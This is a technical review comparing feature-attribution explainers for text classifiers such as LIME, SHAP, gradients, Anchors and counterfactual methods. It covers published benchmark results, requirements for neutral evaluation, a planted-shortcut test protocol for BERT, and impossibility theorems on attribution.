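Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *EvalxNLP*, present software for comparing explainers and demonstrate it on XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, with film reviews. They ran eight explainers and nine metrics. Their four faithfulness metrics produced three different winners:

| Explainer | Soft comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Soft sufficiency (lower is better) | Area under the masking curve (lower is better) | Normalized area under the token-dropping curve (lower is better) |
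|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | **0.251** | **0.001** | 0.501 | 0.956 |
| LIME | 0.089 | 0.002 | **0.488** | 0.920 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.510 | **0.882** |
| Integrated gradients | 0.116 | 0.009 | 0.508 | 0.891 |
| SHAP | 0.118 | 0.047 | 0.515 | 0.947 |

The plain gradient ranks first of the eight explainers on both soft metrics but last on token dropping. DeepLIFT ranks first on token dropping but seventh and sixth on the soft metrics. Dhaini and colleagues write that DeepLIFT gives the most faithful explanations, "particularly on soft metrics", but their own figures contradict this.

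The plain gradient may do well on the soft metrics partly because it spreads its scores evenly. Huang and Chan showed that soft metrics can favour explainers whose scores are high on average. The two explainers with the most evenly spread scores, the plain gradient and a version of SHAP that includes interactions between words, also have the two highest values for soft comprehensiveness. Without results for random scores, it is hard to tell how much of their lead comes from this even spread.

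SHAP ranked first on all three plausibility metrics, and integrated gradients ranked first on both measures of how concentrated the scores are. Dhaini and colleagues did not invent any of the eight explainers, so they had little reason to favour DeepLIFT, and the mistake in their summary was probably unintentional.

Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, used DistilBERT and SST-2 to compare integrated gradients, Kernel SHAP and attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers to estimate how much each token contributes. Kancharla prefers integrated gradients because it consistently highlighted sentiment words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while attention rollout often highlighted punctuation and special tokens.

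Kancharla's comparison is weak evidence because it judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words were plausible influences on the prediction and published no table of scores. SHAP's unstable results may also reflect the constrained set-up and reshaped inputs more than the method itself. Despite the paper's title, DistilBERT is a small model by current standards.

### Large language models used as classifiers

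None of the six studies tests a current large language model. Basu and Chakraborty come closest, with seven generative models of up to eight billion parameters, including some from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used each one as a classifier on SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI and AG News. They were promoting a way of testing explanations rather than an explainer, so they are reasonably neutral between the two methods they compared, attention weights and gradients.

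In tests that kept only the top-scored words, attention beat random selections of words more often than gradients did in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset. Gradients did worse than random in 14 combinations, and attention did worse in four. In the worst cases, gradients gave the highest scores to function words at the start of the sentence. For three of the models on e-SNLI, the faithfulness results had no detectable correlation with how well the explanations matched words that people had marked.

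This is a poor result for gradients, although combining the derivatives differently might change it. The comparison also leaves out LIME, SHAP and occlusion. Studies that include more explainers on large language models tend to be designed around the researchers' own explainer. Han and colleagues report that Contrast-CAT performs best on Llama-2, and Huang and Chan include their own Grad-ELLM. *Learning to Explain* (2025) ranks explainers by six faithfulness metrics on four models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Its own explainer, ProtoSurE, ranks first, while SHAP has an average rank of 3.60.

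There seems to be no neutral comparison of LIME, SHAP, occlusion and gradients on a current large language model used as a classifier. Outsiders cannot run the gradient explainers on models available only through a company's interface, because these explainers need the network's derivatives.

### The winners side by side

| Study | Explainers | Classifiers and data | Yardstick | First place | Neutrality |
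|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen | LIME, occlusion, plain gradient | Logistic regression, feedforward network; film reviews, newsgroup posts | Word deletion; workers' guesses | Plain gradient or occlusion, by a little | No explainer of the author's own |
| Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni | LIME, DeepLIFT, relevance propagation, two new ones | Convolutional network; Amazon reviews, scientific abstracts | Three human tasks | LIME for guessing the predicted class; no clear winner on the other tasks | Two explainers of their own, but LIME wins the main result |
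| Atanasova and colleagues | LIME, occlusion, Shapley sampling, three gradient explainers | Convolutional network, LSTM, BERT; e-SNLI, film reviews, tweets | Average of five properties | L2-norm gradient explainers in seven of nine combinations, LIME in two | No explainer of their own |
| Cesarini and colleagues | LIME, SHAP, QII, Anchors, global explainers | Linear support vector machine; IMDB | Faithfulness correlation; response time; trust | QII with 1,000 words; Anchors for response time; logistic regression for trust | No explainer of their own |
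| Dhaini and colleagues | LIME, two versions of SHAP, five gradient or propagation explainers | XLM-RoBERTa; film reviews | Nine metrics | Plain gradient, LIME or DeepLIFT for faithfulness; SHAP for plausibility | Promote their software, not an explainer |
| Kancharla | Integrated gradients, SHAP, attention rollout | DistilBERT; SST-2 | The author's inspection | Integrated gradients | No explainer of the author's own, but a constrained set-up for SHAP |
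| Basu and Chakraborty | Attention, gradients | Seven generative language models; SST-2, IMDB, e-SNLI, AG News | Keeping the top-scored words, compared with random words | Attention in 25 of 28 combinations | Promote their test, not an explainer |

The definition of neutrality requires researchers to have about equal experience with every method, as well as no explainer of their own. None of these papers documents equal experience, and Kancharla's trouble with SHAP suggests that it was lacking in that study.

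### Why the winners differ

The L2 norm of the plain gradient can rank near the top or bottom, depending on the test. It was the best explainer overall at finding the shortcuts Bastings and colleagues planted in BERT, but on RoBERTa it had the worst comprehensiveness of the real explainers Zhou and Shah compared.

Most of this reversal probably comes from the difference in evaluation measures. The configuration can't be the cause, since both studies used the L2 norm of the gradient. The classifier is unlikely to account for all of it, because RoBERTa has nearly the same design as BERT and differs mainly in how it was trained.

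The L2 norm has no sign, which matters for comprehensiveness but hardly at all for finding a planted shortcut. Suppose a classifier adds up the contributions of three words, +3, −4 and +1. An explainer that reports only sizes ranks the −4 word first. Deleting that word makes the classifier more confident, so the explainer scores badly on comprehensiveness. An explainer with signs ranks the +3 word first, and deleting that word makes the classifier less confident. If the text also contains a planted token that contributes +20, both explainers rank it first. The gradient was the only established explainer without a sign in Zhou and Shah's comparison, so the missing sign could explain much of its poor result.

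The same distinction makes Atanasova and colleagues' faithfulness results even stranger. Their test also removes top-scored words, yet unsigned scores performed best throughout. Their test measures F1 against the correct labels, whereas comprehensiveness measures the probability of the predicted class, but that difference alone does not seem large enough to reverse the result.

The type of classifier affects how much explainers can differ. If Nguyen's neural network took one number per word as input, as a logistic regression on word counts does, each word had a single derivative and there was no choice between the mean and the L2 norm. Occlusion and gradients also give similar results on a network that is close to linear. Their near-tie on Nguyen's network is therefore weak evidence of how they compare on BERT, where each word has hundreds of derivatives and its effect depends on the words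 around it.

Studies configure explainers with the same name differently. Atanasova and colleagues estimated Shapley values by sampling, Dhaini and colleagues used Partition SHAP, and Kancharla used Kernel SHAP with reshaped inputs. A poor result for one of these is only weak evidence against the others. Kancharla also recommends integrated gradients for transformers without stating the baseline, although the choice of baseline made a large difference on BERT in Bastings and colleagues' tests.

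Averaging can produce an overall winner even when the separate results disagree. Atanasova and colleagues compared methods on five properties, and for BERT on tweets, four different methods each rank first on at least one. Gradient times input with the L2 norm is best on agreement with people and on faithfulness, Shapley sampling on confidence indication, the mean of the plain gradient on rationale consistency, and LIME on dataset consistency. Gradient times input has the best average when the five properties are weighted equally, but someone who wanted explanations to warn them when the classifier was unsure would have reason to choose Shapley sampling, which ranks seventh of the nine configurations on faithfulness.

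## What a fair comparison needs

Different explainers suit different purposes, so a comparison has to start by specifying what the explanations are for. For example, the gradient's L2 norm has no sign. This hardly matters to a developer looking for shortcuts, but it matters a great deal to a moderator who wants to know which words counted against removing a post.

### Deriving the requirements from known faults

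Inventors tend to overstate their explainer's lead because they choose the tests and have a stake in the result, so someone else should choose them. When Boulesteix and colleagues defined neutrality in 2013, they contrasted an author who had published a new method six months earlier with one who had often used several of the methods as a consultant. The consultant is more neutral, but such people are rare. It is more practical for inventors to supply code and advice while an outside evaluator picks the data and scores the results. In 2017, Boulesteix and colleagues proposed labelling the methods A, B and C, so that whoever decides whether a bad result needs debugging does not know which method produced it.

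Neutral authors still have many defensible designs available, and Nießl and colleagues warn that this freedom could tempt less aware researchers into questionable choices. Evaluators should therefore write down the datasets, classifiers, metrics and main measure before they see any results. The plan also has to cover failed runs, such as SHAP running out of memory in Cesarini and colleagues' test. Leaving out failed runs would reward an explainer for failing on difficult cases. Boulesteix and colleagues suggest giving a failed run the score of the reference method or of the worst competitor.

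All explainers must be run on the same trained copy of the classifier, since using different copies may partly explain why two teams reported such different scores for AttCAT. The explainers' scores must also apply to the same units of text. BERT splits rare words into pieces, and gradient explainers score each piece, while LIME gives one score to each distinct word however often it occurs. Adding up the piece scores would favour long words when scores cannot be negative, so evaluators might give each word the highest score among its pieces. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) argues that explainers should not be penalised for picking different tokens within the same phrase. That seems right for a person who will read the whole phrase anyway, but not for a developer who needs the exact token.

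Explainers also need equal tuning and equal computing budgets. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which introduces an explainer for tabular data, ran every explainer with default settings on the grounds that tuning one for each model is impractical in automated systems. All defaults take the same effort, but some work much better than others. Computing times also differed widely. Explaining a whole test set took about 0.1 seconds with AGOP-IxG, 2 with integrated gradients, 15 with LIME and 33 with SHAP. It would be fairer to give every explainer the same number of attempts at finding a good configuration and the same limit on computation. The tuning has to use separate data, or the final scores will partly reflect which configuration happened to suit the test data. Results for the defaults are still worth reporting, because many users never change them.

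A metric that alters texts the way one explainer does gives that explainer an advantage. Evaluators should therefore pick a perturbation that no competing explainer uses or, better, a test that needs no perturbation. They also need a floor and a ceiling to interpret the scores. In Zhou and Shah's test, for example, LIME covered 90% of the distance from random scores to the beam search on comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, and integrated gradients covered 67%.

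The last requirement concerns chance. If two methods differ by d on average, and the difference has a standard deviation of s from one dataset to the next, the number of datasets needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (s / d)²

In the 2017 example, d is 3 percentage points of error and s is 7, so n is 43. Most of the comparisons that Boulesteix and colleagues examined used between 2 and 11 datasets. Training runs are another source of chance variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) describes the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for this by repeatedly redrawing both the training runs and the test texts and recomputing the difference each time. Using the same draws for both competitors keeps the comparison paired, and the spread of the differences gives an interval.

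A fair comparison needs to report the result of each test alongside the average. With the LSTM, gradient times input averages 0.81 over Bastings and colleagues' six tests on film reviews, but it scores only 0.35 on one of them.

### Comparing scores, rules and edited texts

Sarpong and Commey propose a check to run before concluding that two explainers disagree. It confirms that both explain the same output in the same units of text, compares their baselines and their definitions of a missing word, and measures each one's approximation error against a run with a larger budget. Only a difference that remains after these steps is a real disagreement. By this standard, the plain gradient and Kernel SHAP do not disagree, because they compute different quantities. Explainers that compute different quantities are still comparable if they share a task, and a developer could use either of these two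 to look for shortcuts.

Explanations in different forms are harder to compare. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, argues that no single form of explanation or metric is sufficient for every task. Even among explainers that list important words, some return pairs of words or phrases that influence the prediction together. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) takes the top three phrase pairs and gives the other explanations and the random reference the same number of tokens. For BERT on pairs of sentences, the best agreement between phrase pairs and human annotations was 78% for the tokens alone and 57% when the pairing also had to match, a test that can't be applied to explainers that return single tokens.

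Comparing rules with word scores raises a different problem, because the two can differ without either being wrong. Lopardo and Garreau (2022), in *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, ran LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough to see which words matter. One classifier outputs "positive" if a review contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives "good" the highest score and gives "not" and "bad" smaller positive scores, while Anchors returns only "good". An anchor is a shortest set of words that preserves the prediction at least 95% of the time when Anchors randomly removes other words, and "good" alone meets that condition.

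Anchors can also omit a word because it occurs too often. Suppose the classifier needs both "very" and "good". When a review contains "very" four times, the anchor includes both words, but a fifth "very" makes the word disappear from the anchor. The reason is that Anchors removes each occurrence separately with probability ½. If the anchor is just "good", the chance that at least one of m copies of "very" survives is

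1 − (½)ᵐ

This is 0.938 for four copies and 0.969 for five, and only the value for five passes the 95% threshold.

Lopardo and Garreau then used logistic regressions, where each word's true contribution is its weight times its value in the text. They compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the true ranking, and scored the overlap by dividing the number of words on both lists by the number on either. Anchors averaged 0.67 on restaurant reviews, 0.29 on Yelp and 0.22 on IMDB, and they report that LIME did better. But this test favours methods that look for the most important words, whereas Anchors searches for words that are enough to preserve the prediction. A test of whether the chosen words do that would favour Anchors.

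Counterfactual explanations need other tests. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compares five ways of editing a text to change BERT's prediction. It uses 1,000 texts each from SST-2 and QNLI; the QNLI task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. HotFlip uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. CLOSS does too, but considers only replacements that are likely under a language model. Polyjuice rewrites texts with a specially trained GPT-2, and the two versions of FIZLE prompt GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model. Perplexity measures how unlikely the new text is under GPT-2, so lower values suggest more natural wording.

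| Method | Share of predictions changed, SST-2 | Share of predictions changed, QNLI | Similarity to original, SST-2 | Similarity to original, QNLI | Perplexity, SST-2 | Perplexity, QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSS | **0.96** | **0.99** | 0.75 | **0.95** | 489 | 102 |
| HotFlip | 0.63 | 0.88 | **0.86** | 0.92 | 653 | 132 |
| FIZLE, naive | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 277 | **69** |
| FIZLE, guided | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 312 | 80 |
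| Polyjuice | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.69 | **139** | 80 |

CLOSS changes the most predictions, while the methods that have a language model write the whole text produce the most natural wording. The ranking also depends on the dataset, since the naive version of FIZLE scores 0.88 on one and 0.42 on another. Similarity and perplexity are hard to interpret for edits that fail to change the prediction. A method that returned every text unchanged would have perfect similarity and natural wording without explaining anything. McAleese and Keane appear to include failed edits in these two measures, so a fairer test would compute them only for texts on which every method succeeded.

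None of these measures applies to a list of scores. To compare all the forms, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a separate model, or simulated user, for each explainer in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. The model receives what a user would see in a study, such as an input and its explanation, and learns to answer the user's question, such as what the classifier will predict. Its accuracy on new inputs shows how much the explanation helps. They tested LIME, SHAP, Anchors and other methods this way, and where the simulated users' accuracy differed significantly between explainers, human users' accuracy differed in a similar way. However, a simulated user might learn a code that people would miss. For example, if an explainer highlighted commas whenever the prediction was negative, the simulated user could score perfectly even though the explanations were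 useless to people.

Planted shortcut words allow a more direct comparison. A list of scores succeeds if the planted word is at the top, an anchor succeeds if it contains the word, and an edited text succeeds if it changes the word, as long as each method may pick the same number of words. A language model that edits reviews without consulting the classifier would probably replace "superb" and leave the planted word alone. That edit fails a developer who is looking for shortcuts, even if the new review sounds natural.

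### A protocol for a sentiment classifier

Suppose a team has trained BERT to classify film reviews, some short and some long, and suspects that the model relies on shortcuts. The team plans to read the few top-scored words in each of many reviews and needs to choose an explainer. The team could adapt Bastings and colleagues' protocol as follows.

1. **Write the plan.** An evaluator who invented none of the explainers records every choice below and publishes the plan before training anything.
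2. **Plant the shortcuts.** The evaluator plants a single token, a token in context and an ordered pair in both SST-2 and IMDB, which makes six tests. Invented surnames replace conspicuous tokens like #0. Each text also gets a decoy, an equally rare surname that appears equally often in both classes.
3. **Train the classifiers.** Each test gets ten copies of BERT with different random seeds, or 60 in all. Another 20 copies, ten per dataset, learn from the original data. The 60 must get at least 99% of the synthetic test texts right and the 20 must stay near 50%. Swapping one decoy for another must not change the predictions.
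4. **Tune the explainers.** Twelve further classifiers, two per test, contain different planted surnames. Each explainer gets up to six configurations on 100 texts per classifier, and the one with the best average goes forward.
5. **Run the test.** The evaluator runs each chosen configuration, and each explainer's default, on 200 new texts for each of the 60 classifiers. Code letters replace the explainers' names until the analysis is complete.

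| Explainer | Configurations to try | Maximum cost per text, in classifier runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | L1 norm, L2 norm or mean; logit or probability | 3 |
| Gradient times input | Logit or probability | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, 1,000 steps | Zero, mask or padding baseline; logit or probability | 3,000 |
| Occlusion | Deletion, mask or unknown-word token; logit or probability | About 20 on SST-2, 200 on IMDB |
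| LIME, 3,000 copies | Deletion, mask or unknown-word token; logit or probability | 3,000 |
| Kernel SHAP, 3,000 copies | Deletion, mask or unknown-word token; logit or probability | 3,000 |

A gradient counts as three runs of the model because it needs a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass takes roughly twice as much compute as the forward pass. Gradient times input has only two obvious configurations, so equal tuning here means that every method has the same limit on how many configurations can be tried.

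The main measure is precision, the share of planted words among the one or two top-ranked words. It involves no perturbation, so it doesn't favor any method by resembling how that method works. Its maximum is 1, and random scores provide the lower baseline. Another baseline ranks words by how unevenly they occur across the two classes in the training data. If this simple count finds the shortcuts just as well, the developers don't need an explainer. The count should fail on the ordered pair because both words occur equally often in each class.

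The three secondary measures don't affect the choice of winner. One is how far down the ranking a developer must read to find every planted word. Another is comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, with words from other reviews as replacements because none of the competing methods uses them. A beam search for the ranking that scores best on this measure provides the ceiling, but only on SST-2. Even if the search keeps only one partial ranking at a time, it needs about n(n + 1) runs for a text of n words, which is 420 for 20 words and 40,200 for 200.

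The remaining secondary measure uses weaker shortcuts, because Eshuijs and colleagues object that tests like Bastings and colleagues' cover only extreme cases. For another 20 classifiers, the planted surname agrees with the label only 80% of the time. The evaluator then counts only reviews in which inserting the surname changes the prediction, since the classifier may not have used it in the others. But this condition favours occlusion, because it is the same as the prediction changing when the surname is removed.

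To pick a winner, the evaluator averages precision within each of the six tests and then over the six, and uses the Multi-Bootstrap to compute a 95% interval for the difference between each pair of explainers. An explainer wins if it meets three conditions:

- its lead over every other explainer is more than 0.05 across the whole interval;
- it is never more than 0.10 behind the best explainer on any single test;
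- it has higher average precision than both the random scores and the word count.

A lead of 0.05 means finding one more of every twenty planted words. If the lead were smaller, most developers would probably prefer the faster explainer. With 60 classifiers, the sample-size formula gives an 80% chance that a true lead of 0.10 will clear the threshold against one rival, provided the difference between explainers has a standard deviation of at most 0.14 across classifiers. The twelve tuning classifiers give a rough early estimate of this standard deviation. If the estimate is above 0.14, the evaluator should train more copies before the test starts.

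If no explainer meets all three conditions, there is no clear winner. When the top explainers score too closely to separate, the developers should use the one that needs the least computation. When the top explainer fails badly on one test, they should choose based on the length of the reviews or the kind of shortcut they fear. If the word count does best, they should start with it.

Bastings and colleagues' published results show how the rule might work. On BERT, the L2 norm of the gradient averages 0.97 over the same six combinations of dataset and shortcut, compared with 0.85 for LIME and 0.70 for integrated gradients with a mask baseline. The gradient would win if repeated training confirmed its 0.12 lead over LIME. On the LSTM, LIME averages 0.86 and integrated gradients with an unknown-word baseline 0.85, so there would be no clear winner. The developers could then choose integrated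 gradients, which did about as well with 100 steps as with 1,000. Since Bastings and colleagues had no separate tuning data, these averages may be slightly too high.

The result would apply only to BERT, English film reviews and shortcuts made of words. A team that switched to another kind of model would have to repeat the test.

### Software, cards and checklists

Existing software libraries cover parts of this work. According to Dhaini and colleagues, Captum has 22 attribution methods but only two metrics, and the text-specific library ferret has five explainers and six metrics. Their own library, EvalxNLP, has eight explainers, nine metrics and three datasets with human annotations. Such libraries make it easy to run every explainer on the same classifier and reduce the errors that come from rewriting each method, but they also make it easy to run everything with default settings and report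 whichever metric looks best.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, propose a form for anyone who introduces a metric for explanations. The XAI Evaluation Card has twelve fields in four groups:

- **Identity:** the metric's name, the property it measures, and whether its evidence comes from automatic tests, ordinary users or experts at work.
- **Scope:** the models and data on which the results hold, and the metric's assumptions.
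- **Validation:** available code, evidence that the metric works, known failures, and "gaming risk", meaning ways to score well without a better explanation.
- **Relationships:** similar metrics, what to do when they conflict, and limitations.

The gaming-risk field is the most useful for comparing explainers. In the planted test, for example, an explainer could give high scores to rare words without querying the classifier and still find #0 every time. The worked protocol includes decoys for this reason.

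The Card should have fields for the metric's formula and for whether higher is better, but it has neither. Gipiškis and Kurasova's example, a Card for the area under the deletion curve, shows why both are needed. They warn that an explainer could get a "high" score by removing features whose removal makes the input look unnatural, so that confidence collapses. But a collapse in confidence makes the area smaller, so the explainer would get a low score, which is the better result on this metric.

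Sarpong and Commey's checklist covers the explainer instead of the metric. Its ten items are the model and output, the units of text, the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, the path or sampling method, the axioms satisfied, the approximation error and random seeds, sanity checks, at least one faithfulness metric and one stability metric, and known failure modes. If the studies of text explainers had followed it, readers would know several details that are now unclear, such as which baseline Kancharla used.

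However, an author can complete the checklist and still make an unfair comparison. It allows authors to choose freely among faithfulness metrics, even after seeing the results. One of Sarpong and Commey's two example answers, for a credit-risk classifier, reports an infidelity of 0.012 but gives no value for random scores or a rival method, so a reader cannot tell whether 0.012 is good. The checklist also excludes rules and counterfactuals.

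| Requirement | EvalxNLP | Evaluation Card | Reporting checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Left to users | Partly, when metrics conflict | Left to users |
| Neutral authors or outside evaluator | Left to users | Left to users | Left to users |
| Choices fixed before results | Left to users | Left to users | Left to users |
| Same classifier and text units | Makes this easy | Records the type of model and data | Records both |
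| Equal tuning and budget | Left to users | Left to users | Records settings and budget, but does not equalize them |
| Metric that matches no competitor | Offers several metrics | Records assumptions and gaming risk | Records how the explainer alters texts |
| Random and metric-solving references | Left to users | Left to users | Left to users |
| Several classifiers, paired tests, intervals | Left to users | Asks only about the metric's stability | Records the explainer's seeds and variance |
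| Every result as well as averages | Gives results per text and per dataset | Left to users | Left to users |

All three leave their users to handle neutrality, advance planning and the two references. A published plan with a Card for each metric and a completed checklist for each explainer could supply most of what is missing.

### Cost, expertise and tuning to the test

The protocol's main test needs 92 trained classifiers and about 280 million classifier runs, nearly all of them for LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients. At 1,000 runs a second, this would take a little over three days on one machine. That is practical for a company or a university group, though perhaps not for a student. Anyone with less computing power can narrow the claim, for example by testing only short reviews. Cutting the ten seeds to one would save more computation, but it would then be impossible to tell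 a real lead from a lucky training run. Studies with human users cost far more per explainer, so simulated users are useful for deciding which explainers are worth showing to people.

The shortage of neutral experts is harder to solve. In *Methods for adjusting for covariate measurement error in flexible modelling*, Thiébaut, Perperouglou and colleagues (2026) show one way around it in statistics. They compared methods for recovering the shape of a relationship from inaccurate measurements. Three teams of experts each worked on the methods they knew best, while a separate team created five datasets, kept the true shapes secret and scored the results. SIMEX, the method the scoring team had expected to do worst, came first in this round. The experts could not have tuned it to the answers, because none of them knew the true shapes. They then handed over their code, and the scoring team ran it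 on 150 new datasets.

The arrangement would suit explainers well, because a LIME specialist and a gradient specialist could each tune their own method on the twelve tuning classifiers and submit code without seeing the test. But Thiébaut and colleagues found it difficult to organize and slow to adapt. After seeing the results, some experts worried that one of the curve-fitting techniques was a poor choice, so the group added another. They concede that adding it late weakens any conclusion in its favour. Each correction method had only one team, so a low rank might reflect the team's skill and not the method. Assigning two teams to each explainer would help to separate skill from method, but it would double the effort.

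Journals can make neutral work more attractive by welcoming neutral comparisons of existing methods, as *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) recommends. It also recommends that authors disclose any stake in a method they test. Papers that introduce an explainer are a readily available source of evidence on how its rivals compare with each other, since their authors have less reason to favour one rival over another. Boulesteix and colleagues raised this idea in 2013, but warned that such authors probably give the rivals less attention than a neutral study would.

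Developers will also tune new explainers to any fixed benchmark. Evaluators can make tuning harder by keeping the test classifiers private, changing the planted words each round and limiting how often anyone may submit. They can publish the rules and the old tests so that others can check the scoring. But developers would still know that the test involves planted words, and an explainer could become very good at finding them while remaining poor at detecting a classifier's reliance on style. Each round should therefore include at least one kind of shortcut that earlier rounds did not.

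## Whether one explainer can be best

People who ask for the best explainer may mean any of three things:

- **First on every test.** No rival beats it on any reasonable metric, dataset or classifier.
- **First on average.** It loses some tests but comes out ahead when someone combines them all.
- **First for one stated use and model.** It beats its rivals at one job, such as finding shortcuts in a particular BERT classifier of film reviews.

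Authors often claim that a method is generally better based on its average score over a few tests. But a user mostly needs to know which method works for one purpose and one classifier.

### The argument against a universal best

The argument that no explainer can come first on every test has four premises:

1. A list of word scores leaves out part of what a classifier does with a text, unless each word contributes independently of the others.
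2. A test of faithfulness checks how well the scores answer one kind of question, such as what happens when someone deletes a word.
3. When words interact, the scores that answer one question best may answer another badly.
4. At least two of these conflicting questions are reasonable ones to ask.

An explainer gives one list of scores per text, so on at least one reasonable test some other list would do better.

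Sarpong and Commey's conclusion that there is "no assumption-free feature-attribution method" supports the idea behind the first two premises. The claim about interacting words is mathematical, but the claim that the conflicting questions are reasonable is about users. The argument needs this second claim because anyone can invent a metric that favours a given explainer, and losing on an invented metric would mean little.

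### The no-free-lunch theorem

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022; not the Contrast-CAT team) prove a theorem about how explanations fail. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that imitates the classifier f on altered copies of one input, drawn by a rule called a neighbourhood. They show that eight common explainers fit this description and differ only in their neighbourhoods and in how they measure error. Occlusion removes one feature at a time, LIME and Kernel SHAP remove many at once with different weights, and the plain gradient uses tiny shifts to the input.

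Let G be the set of simple models that an explanation may use, such as all linear models, and let ℓ measure the error at one input z. Define

d(f, G) = min over g in G of [ max over all inputs z of ℓ(f, g, z) ]

The quantity d(f, G) is the smallest worst-case error that any simple model in the class G can achieve when imitating f. According to the theorem, if an explanation g imitates f to within some error ε in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood in which g's largest error is at least d(f, G).

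The proof uses a neighbourhood that includes the input where g's error is largest. By definition, no simple model can have a largest error below d(f, G), so g's error at that input is at least d(f, G).

The theorem has few conditions. The error can be zero only if g and f agree throughout the neighbourhood. The classifier must lie outside G, because otherwise d(f, G) is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. The theorem does not limit how far the bad neighbourhood can reach, so the input where g fails may be nothing like the original text.

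In the toy review, though, the failure appears after deleting only one or two words. Suppose we predict the fall in output by adding up the scores of the deleted words. Deleting "great" or "superb" alone doesn't change the output, but deleting both lowers it by 0.4, so no pair of scores can predict all three results.

| Scores for "great" and "superb" | Error for each one-word deletion | Error for the two-word deletion | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
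|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (occlusion) | 0 | 0.4 | 0.133 | 0.053 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 (Shapley values) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.133 | 0.027 |
| 0.133 and 0.133 (a compromise) | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.018 |

The means cover three deletions: "great", "superb" and both. For scores a and b, the three errors are |a|, |b| and |0.4 − a − b|. They add up to at least 0.4, so at least one of them must be 0.4/3 (about 0.133) or more. Setting both scores to 0.4/3 makes all three errors equal to 0.4/3, so d(f, G) is about 0.133 if ℓ is the absolute error. This compromise has the smallest worst error, but it gets none of the three deletions exactly right.

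The theorem shows that every explanation fails somewhere, but not that a rival does better there. For word scores, a rival does, because another list is exactly right for any deletion that one list gets wrong. No list is therefore best for every deletion. If the classifier instead added 0.2 to the output for each of the two words, scores of 0.2 would be right for every deletion, and occlusion and Shapley values would agree.

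The theorem does not apply to some explainers. The gradient's L2 norm, for example, has no sign, so it does not predict how the output will change.

Han and colleagues illustrate the theorem with neural networks that use tabular data to predict life expectancy in different countries or whether borrowers keep up with payments. They altered the features that each explainer ranked highest or lowest and measured the change in output. When they set features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added random noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, did best.

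### What the impossibility theorems cover

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about fewer explainers, those that satisfy completeness and are linear. These include SHAP and integrated gradients. Linear means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

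Suppose a user wants to know how a model responds to small changes in one feature, for example whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The user sees only the explainer's scores. Sensitivity is the probability of detecting one of the two behaviours when the model has it, and specificity is the probability of ruling it out when the model has the other. Both are for the least favourable model. The main theorem then states that

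specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A user who ignores the scores and flips a coin achieves equality, so the scores guarantee no advantage over guessing.

A complete explainer can give a feature the same score in two models that respond in opposite ways to a small increase in that feature. Suppose each model has a single feature x, with an input of x = 1 and a baseline of 0. The first model outputs x. The second outputs 4x up to x = 0.5 and 3 − 2x after that. Both outputs go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, so any complete explainer gives x a score of 1 in both models. But raising x slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

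The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user asks about. It also assumes that the class of possible models includes ones with bends like the one in this example, which is true of neural networks of reasonable size. Bilodeau and colleagues say they could extend the proof to discrete features with more than a few possible values.

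The theorem does not directly apply to SHAP scores for words, because a word that is either present or absent has only two values. It can apply to integrated gradients, which work on embeddings, but then the question is odd. Harbecke (2021) points out in the thesis *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that real texts are isolated points in embedding space. A tiny shift therefore leads to an input that corresponds to no text.

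A similar ambiguity arises with whole words. In the toy review, the two words each have a Shapley value of 0.2 whether the classifier needs both words or either one is enough, so a user cannot tell from these values whether deleting "great" would lower the output by 0 or by 0.4.

The theorem does not cover the plain gradient or occlusion. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always detects whether a model is sensitive to a small enough change in a feature. Occlusion falls outside the theorem because its scores don't have to sum to a particular total.

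The failures also occur outside the worst case. For a simple family of models, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to guessing in almost all tests. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but no explainer clearly beat guessing on images.

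*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) contains a related proof that scores for single features fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also has a positive result for explainers that score groups. In the toy review, a group score would predict every deletion correctly by giving an effect of 0 for losing either word and 0.4 for losing both. However, the explanation would be longer, because a text has many more groups of words than words.

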